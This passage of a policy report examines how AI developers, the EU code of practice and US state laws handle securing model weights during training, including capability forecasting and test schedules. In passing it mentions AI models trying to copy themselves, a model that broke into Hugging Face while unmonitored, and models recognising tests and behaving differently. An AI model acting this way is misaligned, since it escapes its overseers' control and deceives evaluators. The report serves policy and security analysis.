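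| Microsoft, February 2025 | A high-risk or critical-risk rating | Tests during and after pre-training | Pause development and deployment if the risk remains too high |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Reaching a critical capability threshold | Tests during training | No deployment |

Developers' frameworks focus less on release than their reputation suggests. Most allow for stronger security before public release, and some allow for tests during training. But few require a company to stop training because the weights aren't secure enough, and those that do mostly reserve this requirement for the highest category of danger.

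### Why a test result can come too late

A developer can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. If the test shows that the model requires stronger security, copies of its weights are already on test machines, in backups and on the servers used for reinforcement learning. The developer can protect the weights better from that day on but can't recover a copy that someone has already taken. An attacker who broke into the network months earlier may also still be there.

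This kind of timing works well enough for safeguards against misuse by customers, who have no access to a model before its release. But companies have in effect applied a method designed for release decisions to theft, which becomes a danger as soon as the first useful checkpoint is saved to disk.

The delay can last months. Suppose a developer tests its model every 30 days, takes a week to interpret the results and then needs 90 days to install the missing controls. A model that crosses a threshold just after one test would have too little protection for 127 days, longer than many training stages. More frequent tests would remove at most 30 of those days. Installing the controls accounts for 90, so the developer would gain more by starting that work earlier.

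Tests can also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them, and that better methods may reveal more later. A checkpoint may therefore have crossed a threshold some time before a test first detects it.

For example, Astra already existed when tests led OpenAI to conclude, on the night of August 6, 2026, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced stronger encryption and protection for the weights only after that, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra probably had some protection before then, since in May OpenAI had listed encryption among its controls for unreleased weights. But for some unknown period, it had less protection than OpenAI thought a model of that kind needed.

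Developers can answer this objection by setting the warning threshold below the dangerous level, as Google does, or by treating a model as dangerous when they can't show that it isn't, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. OpenAI also reports treating models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it. These practices shorten the delay and can remove it if abilities grow slowly enough.

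Once a company has built the security that one High model needs, it can also train the next model behind the same defenses from the first step. By this argument, the gap affects only the first model to cross each threshold. The argument is strong when a developer's models stay within one level for several generations. But the first model across a new threshold is also the least likely to be matched by a model that anyone can download, so the gap occurs when a theft would do the most additional harm.

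Another reply is that protection should be proportionate to risk. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Guarding every weak checkpoint as if it were the strongest model in the world would be wasteful, and slowing research also sets back safety work. But a company can respond only to the risk it sees. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

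The best remedy in the existing frameworks is the forecast. OpenAI already requires extra protection for a model it expects to reach Critical. In theory this solves the problem, because a company can make a forecast before training starts. To have much effect, the rule would need a deadline for writing the forecast down, a person responsible for it, and a level of protection that follows automatically. Without these, a company that made no forecast, or an optimistic one, would break no clear rule.

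Outsiders have proposed triggers that leave less to the developer's judgment. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues for safeguards that also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors (Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal. A developer would file a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor and would have to wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

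The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, including one from pre-training, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Training could continue during the wait. The author chose not to block it, partly because doing so would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. As written, the proposal would reduce harm from internal use but not from theft, because developers would still be storing increasingly capable weights.

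But the same comparison could work for security. A developer could build its defenses for a particular level of capability and require the next level of security as soon as any checkpoint exceeded the strongest model those defenses were meant to protect. It would only have to show that the checkpoint was clearly stronger than the previous model, which is much easier than proving that it could build a weapon or hack a power grid. The next level of security would still have to be ready by then, so the developer would have to start building it based on a forecast, before the training run had produced anything to test.

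## What laws and official codes require before release

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that cover unreleased models in some way. A developer can't rewrite these laws when they become inconvenient, as it can with its own framework. The EU's rules go furthest in tying security to what an unfinished model can do. The state laws mainly require a company to describe its security measures and follow them.

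### The binding duty in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for their most advanced models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce it, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

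The Act doesn't spell out what "adequate" means. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that does, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which must show that it complies in some other way.

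### What the code requires for a half-trained model

Under Commitment 6 of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must protect a model along its "entire model lifecycle", until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. In its guidelines on the Act, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission considers this lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run". The lifecycle includes everything the company does to the model afterward, so a signatory can't treat the base model as a separate model and secure only the finished product. The code's glossary also includes versions with few or no safeguards, which covers helpful-only models.

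Measure 6.1 requires the company to name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, a category that under the code includes AI models that try to copy themselves. It must also include outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to the attacker that defines RAND's SL3. Defense against states is mandatory only if the company expects states to attack. The company has to base its choice on the model's "current and expected capabilities", so it can't set a low goal early in training just because the model isn't capable yet.

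Measure 6.2 covers the controls that meet this goal. An appendix lists those for unreleased weights: a register of every device and location that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption, and a check, at least every six months, of who has access. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same purpose. It may also stage the controls "in line with the increase in model capabilities". An early checkpoint can therefore have lighter protection than a late one, but the schedule must follow the model's capabilities, and the code does not permit a company to wait until release to apply them.

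To follow that schedule, the company has to know what the model can do. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at trigger points, which the company may define by elapsed time, computing power used, stage of development or who has access. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely. Measure 1.1 requires the company to justify its trigger points in its framework and to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any of its existing ones.

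Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to fix the problem before continuing.

Suppose a company expects its next model to enter a new risk category and sets trigger points at a quarter and a half of the planned computing. The clauses would apply in this order:

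| Point in the run | What the company finds | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Its forecast puts the finished model in the new category | Name the attackers that such a model calls for stopping |
| A quarter of the computing | Light tests show nothing new | Continue; some of the planned controls can wait |
| Half of the computing | Light tests suggest the model will soon enter the category | Assess the model more closely; if theft would soon pose an unacceptable risk, strengthen security before training further |
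| Release | A full assessment finds the risks acceptable | Give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model |
| Retirement | Nobody uses the model any more | Keep protecting the weights until deletion or publication |

If the missing controls take 90 days to install, a company that starts work on them at the halfway test has to stop training for up to 90 days. The code doesn't require companies to build full defenses before a run, but a company that waits risks this pause. The code's rule on stopping training is also broader than those in most companies' own frameworks.

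However, the company decides what counts as acceptable, as long as it leaves a safety margin for things like abilities its tests missed. It also picks the trigger points. The code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and when certain things change afterward. A company whose light tests are too easy might therefore never consider whether to stop.

The AI Office would have trouble noticing. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that detailed model reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market. Before that, the Office mainly sees the company's framework, which describes its processes in general terms. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and must have its framework in place within four weeks of that notification. A company planning a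 much larger run knows before training starts that the model will pass this threshold, so its framework is due by about the sixth week of training.

### The exemption for models weaker than a free download

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. The exemption also keeps the burden on the most advanced developers. The experts who led the drafting expected the safety chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

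The point in training at which a model loses its exemption moves later whenever someone publishes a better model. By the loss formula for training runs, a model that will use four times as much computing as the best downloadable one overtakes it after about 28% of its data. If another company then publishes a model trained with twice as much computing as the previous best, that point moves to a little past halfway. A model 40% of the way through its data would already have lost its exemption, would regain it on the day of the new release, and would lose it again as training continued, perhaps within weeks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes open models catching up with closed ones in only a few months, so such shifts could occur during a long run.

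A developer would be foolish to turn off security while its checkpoints are exempt and turn it back on later. Early checkpoints share storage and staff accounts with later ones, so an attacker who got in during the exempt weeks could still have access after the exemption ended. The exemption makes more sense for an old model in an archive, which will stay the same while free models get better.

It is hard to say what "inferior" means for a model still in training. The glossary specifies that comparisons under Commitment 6 concern a single version of a model, which suggests comparing the current checkpoint as it stands with a finished open model. But a base model answers questions poorly until it is trained to answer them well, so it could be judged inferior to an open assistant that knows less. A thief could remove this disadvantage with a round of training on worked examples. The code requires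 testers to match the skill of likely attackers, including by training the model further, but only for full evaluations. Nothing in Commitment 6 extends this requirement to the exemption.

It is also unclear whether a model has to be worse at everything. Models acquire knowledge earlier in training than skill at mathematics and programming, so a late pre-training checkpoint could rank below an open model on average and still be more useful for biology than any other model a thief could get.

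The same code defines a similar comparison more carefully elsewhere. A company can skip some steps for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, but only if the new model scores no higher on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company allows a wide margin for error. The exemption from Commitment 6 has no such conditions, and it is hard to restate accurately. A sample framework by METR (2025) applies the security duty to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model", which, read literally, would cover any model as capable as the weakest open-weight model.

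The exemption depends on weights being publicly available for download, whether or not the developer meant to publish them. If a frontier model leaked and stayed online, every weaker model could become exempt, and the duty to protect the leaked model could lapse too. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if its checkpoint, given the same extra training as the open model, was still worse at every dangerous ability and would remain so until the next test.

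### Models that never go on sale in Europe

The Act is less clear than the code about unfinished models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds it unclear which activities this exemption includes, and a broad reading could cover all of pre-training and post-training. But recitals 114 and 115 call for cybersecurity throughout a model's entire lifecycle, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

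The two are compatible if the duty is retroactive, making a company that sells a model in the EU responsible for how it protected that model from the start of pre-training. This works for ordinary products but leaves a gap. If someone stole a checkpoint and the company then canceled the release, the duty might never apply.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, as do Kwon and Casper. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent is such a system, so using one in the EU would probably bring the model under the Act. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses a model to build its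 next product would struggle to claim that exemption, though no court has settled the matter. A checkpoint in storage isn't part of any system, so it would come under the Act only as an earlier version of a model that the company sells or uses.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security and no date by which protection must start, so a company that honestly described weak security and kept to it would meet this requirement. Companies may also black out details for security reasons, so outsiders can't always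 tell how strong the protection is.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The invented one-trillion-parameter model would take about 1.2 × 10^26 if it used all its parameters on every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It would pass the EU's threshold after about 8% of that run and California's after about 83%. SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing, so on a literal reading the halfway checkpoint isn't one yet. The definition of a developer suggests otherwise, since nobody could have "initiated the training of" a frontier model if a model in training never counted as one. For a run of 10^27 operations, this ambiguity would affect only the first tenth.

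SB 53 also covers internal use. A company's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" use, and that the states receive summaries without the underlying test results. Opening an early version to the whole staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would surely count as extensive use, but a month of tests by a team of ten might not. Quarterly reports are also infrequent enough that a training run as short as Olmo 3's 56 days could start and finish between two of them.

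For theft, the most important gap is in incident reporting. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report unauthorized access to a model's weights or their removal, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. A company would therefore not have to report that a spy agency had copied a checkpoint if the agency only studied it. The EU's code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

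New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought it close to SB 53, and Kwon and Casper describe the two laws' provisions on internal use as nearly identical. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, so officials will know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), which is half a percent of the $200 million computing cost of this report's hypothetical training run.

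The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses California's wording on unreleased weights, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as generally following the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This could matter a great deal for checkpoints, because an auditor on site can look for copies missing from a company's register, whereas a regulator reading the framework learns only that the company keeps one. But an audit can't make up for a framework that commits the company to too little.

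### The California bill that started before training

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to put reasonable protections against unauthorized access in place before they began to train a covered model. These had to include protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient attackers such as state hackers. Also before training, developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train.

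This came close to requiring developers to build full defenses first, but the protections only had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", so a developer would have had to estimate the risks of a model that didn't exist yet. A low estimate would have justified weaker security. But the developer would have needed a defensible estimate before the first checkpoint, and the state's attorney general could have challenged it in court.

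Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns which models the bill covered and is not a reason to delay protecting a large model's weights.

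SB 53 followed a year later. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces its approach to a state report that emphasized transparency and reporting. That approach made the law easier to pass and to comply with, because a company can describe its practices without proving they are good enough. But SB 1047's discarded clause is still the more useful model for someone deciding how to guard a checkpoint.

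### Federal drafts, a withdrawn rule and an accord

The US has no comparable federal law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It advised developers to estimate a planned model's abilities from those of existing models and to manage the risk of theft. This was sensible advice for the period before a training run.

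A binding export rule issued in January 2025 would have required a license to send abroad the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could have limited where a company kept copies. Like the EU's code, it left out models weaker than the best one anyone could download. It dealt mainly with deliberate transfers, not with how well a company guarded files at home. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

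The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to the same article. If those standards cover stored weights, auditors could start checking how companies guard their checkpoints about a year before Illinois requires any audit.

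## Forecasting a run's capabilities and testing them on the way

A developer that wants its security ready on the first day of a run has to choose a security level before it has a model to test. It estimates the most capable model the run could plausibly produce, then picks the level that would stop the attackers who would want that model. It should plan for the upper end of its estimate, because it can relax its controls later but can't recover a stolen copy.

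There are four main ways to make the estimate, and a developer can combine them:

| Method | What the developer needs | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold on planned computing | The model's size and the amount of training data | Too low, increasingly so as training methods improve |
| Extrapolate from smaller runs | Several small models trained with the same recipe | Small for loss, but too low for abilities |
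| Assume the new model will at least match the last one | The last model's test results | Too low when a model crosses a new threshold |
| Assume the worst until tests rule it out | A list of dangerous abilities, and tests that could show a model lacks them | Too high |

### Thresholds on planned computing

Before a training run starts, its developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so the developer can decide in advance to give stronger security to any run above a certain size. The EU and California use compute thresholds to decide which models their laws cover.

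The main argument for such a threshold is that it is hard to dispute. An auditor can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run, without handling dangerous test questions. A developer also cannot get under it by testing its model badly. And it can be applied on the first day of the run, when there is nothing to test.

The argument against a fixed compute threshold is that the same amount of computing produces a better model every year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold would soon exclude models as capable as those it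 was meant to cover.

The open Olmo models show how large the error can be. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both have 32-billion-parameter versions, with pre-training runs of similar length. Olmo 3 wrote better practical instructions after a tenth of its pre-training than Olmo 2 did at the end of its own. Olmo 2 made up much of the difference in later stages of training.

Anthropic used to account for better training methods by measuring "effective compute". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a new model had four times the effective compute of an old one if it performed as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. The company planned to track this measure during pre-training, using data relevant to dangerous abilities, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question.

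Developers can reasonably use training compute to decide when to start testing a model, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer that uses a compute threshold should set it low and revise it at least once a year.

### Extrapolating from smaller runs

Before an expensive run, developers usually train a series of much smaller models with the same recipe, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned size. This method can predict loss well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

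It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and use it in shared safety standards. He also published some of OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current evaluation data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. (These figures can't be compared with the losses of Chinchilla, because the test data are different.)

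The connection between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics became clear only afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could correctly forecast a loss of 0.70 for its next model and still not know whether the model could break into a power grid.

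Loss has advantages over compute as a trigger for tests. A developer can measure it throughout pre-training without teaching the model to answer questions, and it reflects improvements in data and methods. A commentator from METR whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it a much better measure for this reason. However, different developers' figures are hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and uses its own data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text its models hadn't trained on.

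The larger problem is that loss leaves out post-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov measured this effect in downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

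Forecasts based on test scores have a similar weakness. Suppose someone had taken the Olmo models' instruction-writing scores at 10% and 40% of pre-training and assumed the same gain for every further doubling of the data:

| Model | Score at 10% | Score at 40% | Forecast for 100% | Actual score at 100% | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 32B | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 40.6 |
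| Olmo 3, 7B | 16.0 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 22.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 43.2 |

All three forecasts are too low, by 2 to 5 points for the end of pre-training and by 11 to 28 points for the finished model. The method is crude and was applied to one test, and a professional forecaster would do better. But the cause of the error is general, because early scores contain no information about the better data and extra training that come later.

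A developer can reduce the error by taking its small models through every training stage, including reinforcement learning, before it forecasts the large model's abilities. OpenAI has started to do something similar. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. The company wanted evidence about the models' behavior and its safeguards, but the small runs could also improve a forecast of abilities.

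### Starting from the last model

The easiest forecast is that the next model will be at least as capable as the last one. The developer needs only the last model's test results to make it, and already has the security that corresponds to that level of capability.

This works well while successive models stay within one level of danger. OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3 Codex had safeguards for High cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built on those safeguards a month later for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protection at that level. These safeguards were against misuse, but a company can reuse its weight security in the same way.

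Basing a run's security on the previous model fails when the new model is the first to reach a higher capability level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company placed in the Critical category for cybersecurity. If OpenAI had based Astra's security on any earlier model, it would have protected Astra too weakly. The last model's security is therefore a sensible minimum for the next run, but the developer needs another method to decide whether to go higher.

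### Assuming the worst

Under the fourth method, the developer treats a model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way.

The precaution with Astra proved right. Less than four weeks after OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, it concluded from further tests that the model was. Other cases are harder to judge. In December 2025, OpenAI decided to plan as though its new models could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, also without having established that the model was over its threshold. These cases are few, and companies chose to publicize them, so they can't show how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

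The usual error is to protect a model more than it needs, possibly for a long time. Anthropic warned that there might be a substantial period when it couldn't rule out the risk from models that weren't demonstrably close to a threshold. Without some limit, the method would also require SL5 for every run, and nobody could provide SL5 when RAND defined it. A practical version assumes that the next model will reach the next threshold unless forecasts put it well below that threshold.

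The method protects a run's early copies only if the developer applies it before the run, as OpenAI did with its planning assumption for cybersecurity.

### Why an unfinished model is hard to test

Whatever level of protection a developer chooses, it has to check during the run whether its forecast was right. This is difficult with a base model. If a tester asks it how to exploit a flaw in a program, it may respond with a list of similar questions, because some documents continue that way.

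Testers therefore need to briefly post-train a copy of the checkpoint first. Anthropic required at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and refusing as little as possible. It also tested models without harmlessness training, because it assumed an attacker might steal the weights or get around the refusals. Testers had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, expert prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

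One round of the short training on worked examples took about a day and a half for the larger Olmo 3, and a frontier model would need many more GPUs to finish as quickly. If the checkpoint comes from a stage with a high learning rate, the testers should also lower the rate on their copy, or they will underestimate what a thief could get out of the checkpoint.

Even then, a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Reading the failed attempts helps tell which. A model that finds the flaw but types the command in the wrong format needs better training for the test, while one that looks in the wrong part of the program probably lacks the skill. Anthropic's policy asked testers to explain their results and check that the results reflected the model's abilities rather than problems with the test.

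Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems, since a base model can take them without learning to converse. Their scores can still mislead, because a model gets no credit for a question until it assigns the right answer a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. That probability may rise for weeks while the score hardly moves, so testers can track both.

A developer can also compare the new checkpoint with a base checkpoint from the same stage of the last model's run. Suppose the old checkpoint solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks after the short training, and the last model solved 40% when finished. If the new checkpoint solves 15% after the same training, the developer should expect the new model to solve more than 40% when finished. This estimate is rough, and it will be too low if post-training has improved since the last model.

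A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because a model can rarely solve many difficult tasks by accident. A developer should therefore raise protection promptly after a high score and be slow to lower it after a low one. It should also allow for progress after the test. Anthropic left some room in its assessments for the chance that someone would steal a model and improve it over the following months, though it admitted that this was very hard to estimate.

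### The gap between tests

Developers also have to test often enough. Suppose a 100-day run proceeds at constant speed and ends with eight times the compute of the last model the developer tested. The run matches that model's compute after 12.5 days, then reaches twice that amount on day 25 and four times on day 50.

Testing each time training compute doubles would leave the last 50 days of a 100-day run unchecked. The rationale for this schedule is that ability tends to grow by a similar amount with each doubling, so the model may improve no more between days 50 and 100 than between days 25 and 50. But a thief has twice as long in the later period to steal an untested copy. Testing each time compute grows by a factor of 1.4 would add tests around days 35 and 71 and reduce the longest wait between tests to 29 days.

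After a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer still needs time to raise its security. Suppose the model becomes dangerous on day 51, each test takes seven days, including the short post-training, and raising security takes 30 days. (A new secure facility would take far longer.) The next table compares four schedules. Two of them include a safety margin, in which the developer starts raising security when a test shows the ability it expects from a model trained with half the compute of a dangerous one. Here the model reaches that warning level on day 25.5.

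| When the developer tests | Safety margin | Test that raises the alarm | Result arrives | Stronger security ready | Days with too little protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each doubling | None | Day 100 | Day 107 | Day 137 | 86 |
| Every 10 days | None | Day 60 | Day 67 | Day 97 | 46 |
| At each doubling | Half the computing | Day 50 | Day 57 | Day 87 | 36 |
| Every 10 days | Half the computing | Day 30 | Day 37 | Day 67 | 16 |

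With both changes, the gap shrinks from 86 days to 16. The result arrives two weeks before the model becomes dangerous, so the developer could close the remaining gap by pausing the run on day 51 for 16 days. If the developer uses the margin but tests at each doubling, the result arrives on day 57, six days after dangerous copies first exist.

A safety margin measured in compute gives less warning early in a run than late in it. If the model becomes dangerous on day d and the warning level is set at half the compute used by then, the model reaches the warning level on day d/2. The developer gets 12.5 days of notice if the model becomes dangerous on day 25, and 50 days if it does so on day 100. Under the last schedule, the developer may need up to 47 days: ten until the next test, seven for the test and 30 for the security work. The margin is certain to be wide enough only if the model becomes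 dangerous on day 94 or later.

The developer could avoid the problem by starting the security work on the first day of the run, since it would finish on day 30. The calculation assumes that every test works and that ability depends only on compute. If the testers missed the ability on day 30 and found it on day 40, the gap would grow to 26 days.

### What developers have promised

Three developers once published intervals based on effective computing, which would have worked out as follows in the 100-day run:

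| Promise | Interval | Tests the computing rule would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling | Days 25, 50 and 100 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Day 75 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Every fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements in post-training and elicitation | Day 50 |

Anthropic aimed to finish its full assessment within about a month. In the example, the result would come on day 80, when the run had already used 6.4 times as much computing as the last model. The next fourfold increase would come at 16 times, which this run never reaches. But if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's policy said the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger protection was ready.

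These intervals no longer apply, and Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for reports instead. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that significantly increase certain risks. If it determines between reports that an internal model significantly increases those risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 100-day run could start and finish between two reports, and the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has made that determination. The company may test its models much more often than it reports on them, but outsiders can't tell from this schedule when it will test an intermediate checkpoint.

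OpenAI has moved toward more frequent tests without promising a fixed interval. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it explained that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it needed tests it could repeat more easily. In its 2026 governance document, which is less firm, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which permits such tests but doesn't require them. Companies that signed the EU's code must test at trigger points during development, although they choose the points themselves.

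### When a little computing adds a lot of ability

Scheduling tests by total computing works worst during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 scored twice as high as the ordinary V3 assistant on a mathematics competition, after post-training that added only about 5% to the GPU-hours. A developer that tested only when total computing doubled would have no reason to test the model during this stage.

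Developers wouldn't get a warning from the loss either. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, doesn't lower the loss. A model can therefore become much better at long tasks while its loss stays the same.

A developer could instead count only the computing it uses for reinforcement learning, but the earlier problem would return on a smaller scale. In a 32-day stage at constant speed with a first test after one day, tests at each doubling would fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, leaving 16 days between the last two. Weekly tests would be safer, with an extra one whenever the model's success rate on a fixed set of unfamiliar tasks passes the previous model's. Anthropic used calendar time for improvements in post-training because it had no good way to measure them in computing. Snapshots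 from this stage already follow instructions, so testers can usually start at once.

The safety margin also has to change, because a margin set at half the computing of a dangerous model gives little warning when ability can jump within days. Developers can use easier tasks as the warning level. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as an early sign that a model might eventually automate AI research. The company aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of these tasks on its own. Current models have passed that point, but a developer could use the same approach with harder tasks.

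Testing at this stage is also harder because a capable snapshot may recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines call for tracking this, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For each frontier reinforcement-learning run, the guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the written safety argument, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

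This review doesn't depend on how much computing power the run will use, so it could catch a short run that makes a model much more capable. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they mainly address a model's own misconduct. To cover theft as well, the safety argument would have to include a forecast of what the model could do by the end of the run and evidence that the stored weights already had the security such a model needs.

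## What early security costs, and what late security cost OpenAI

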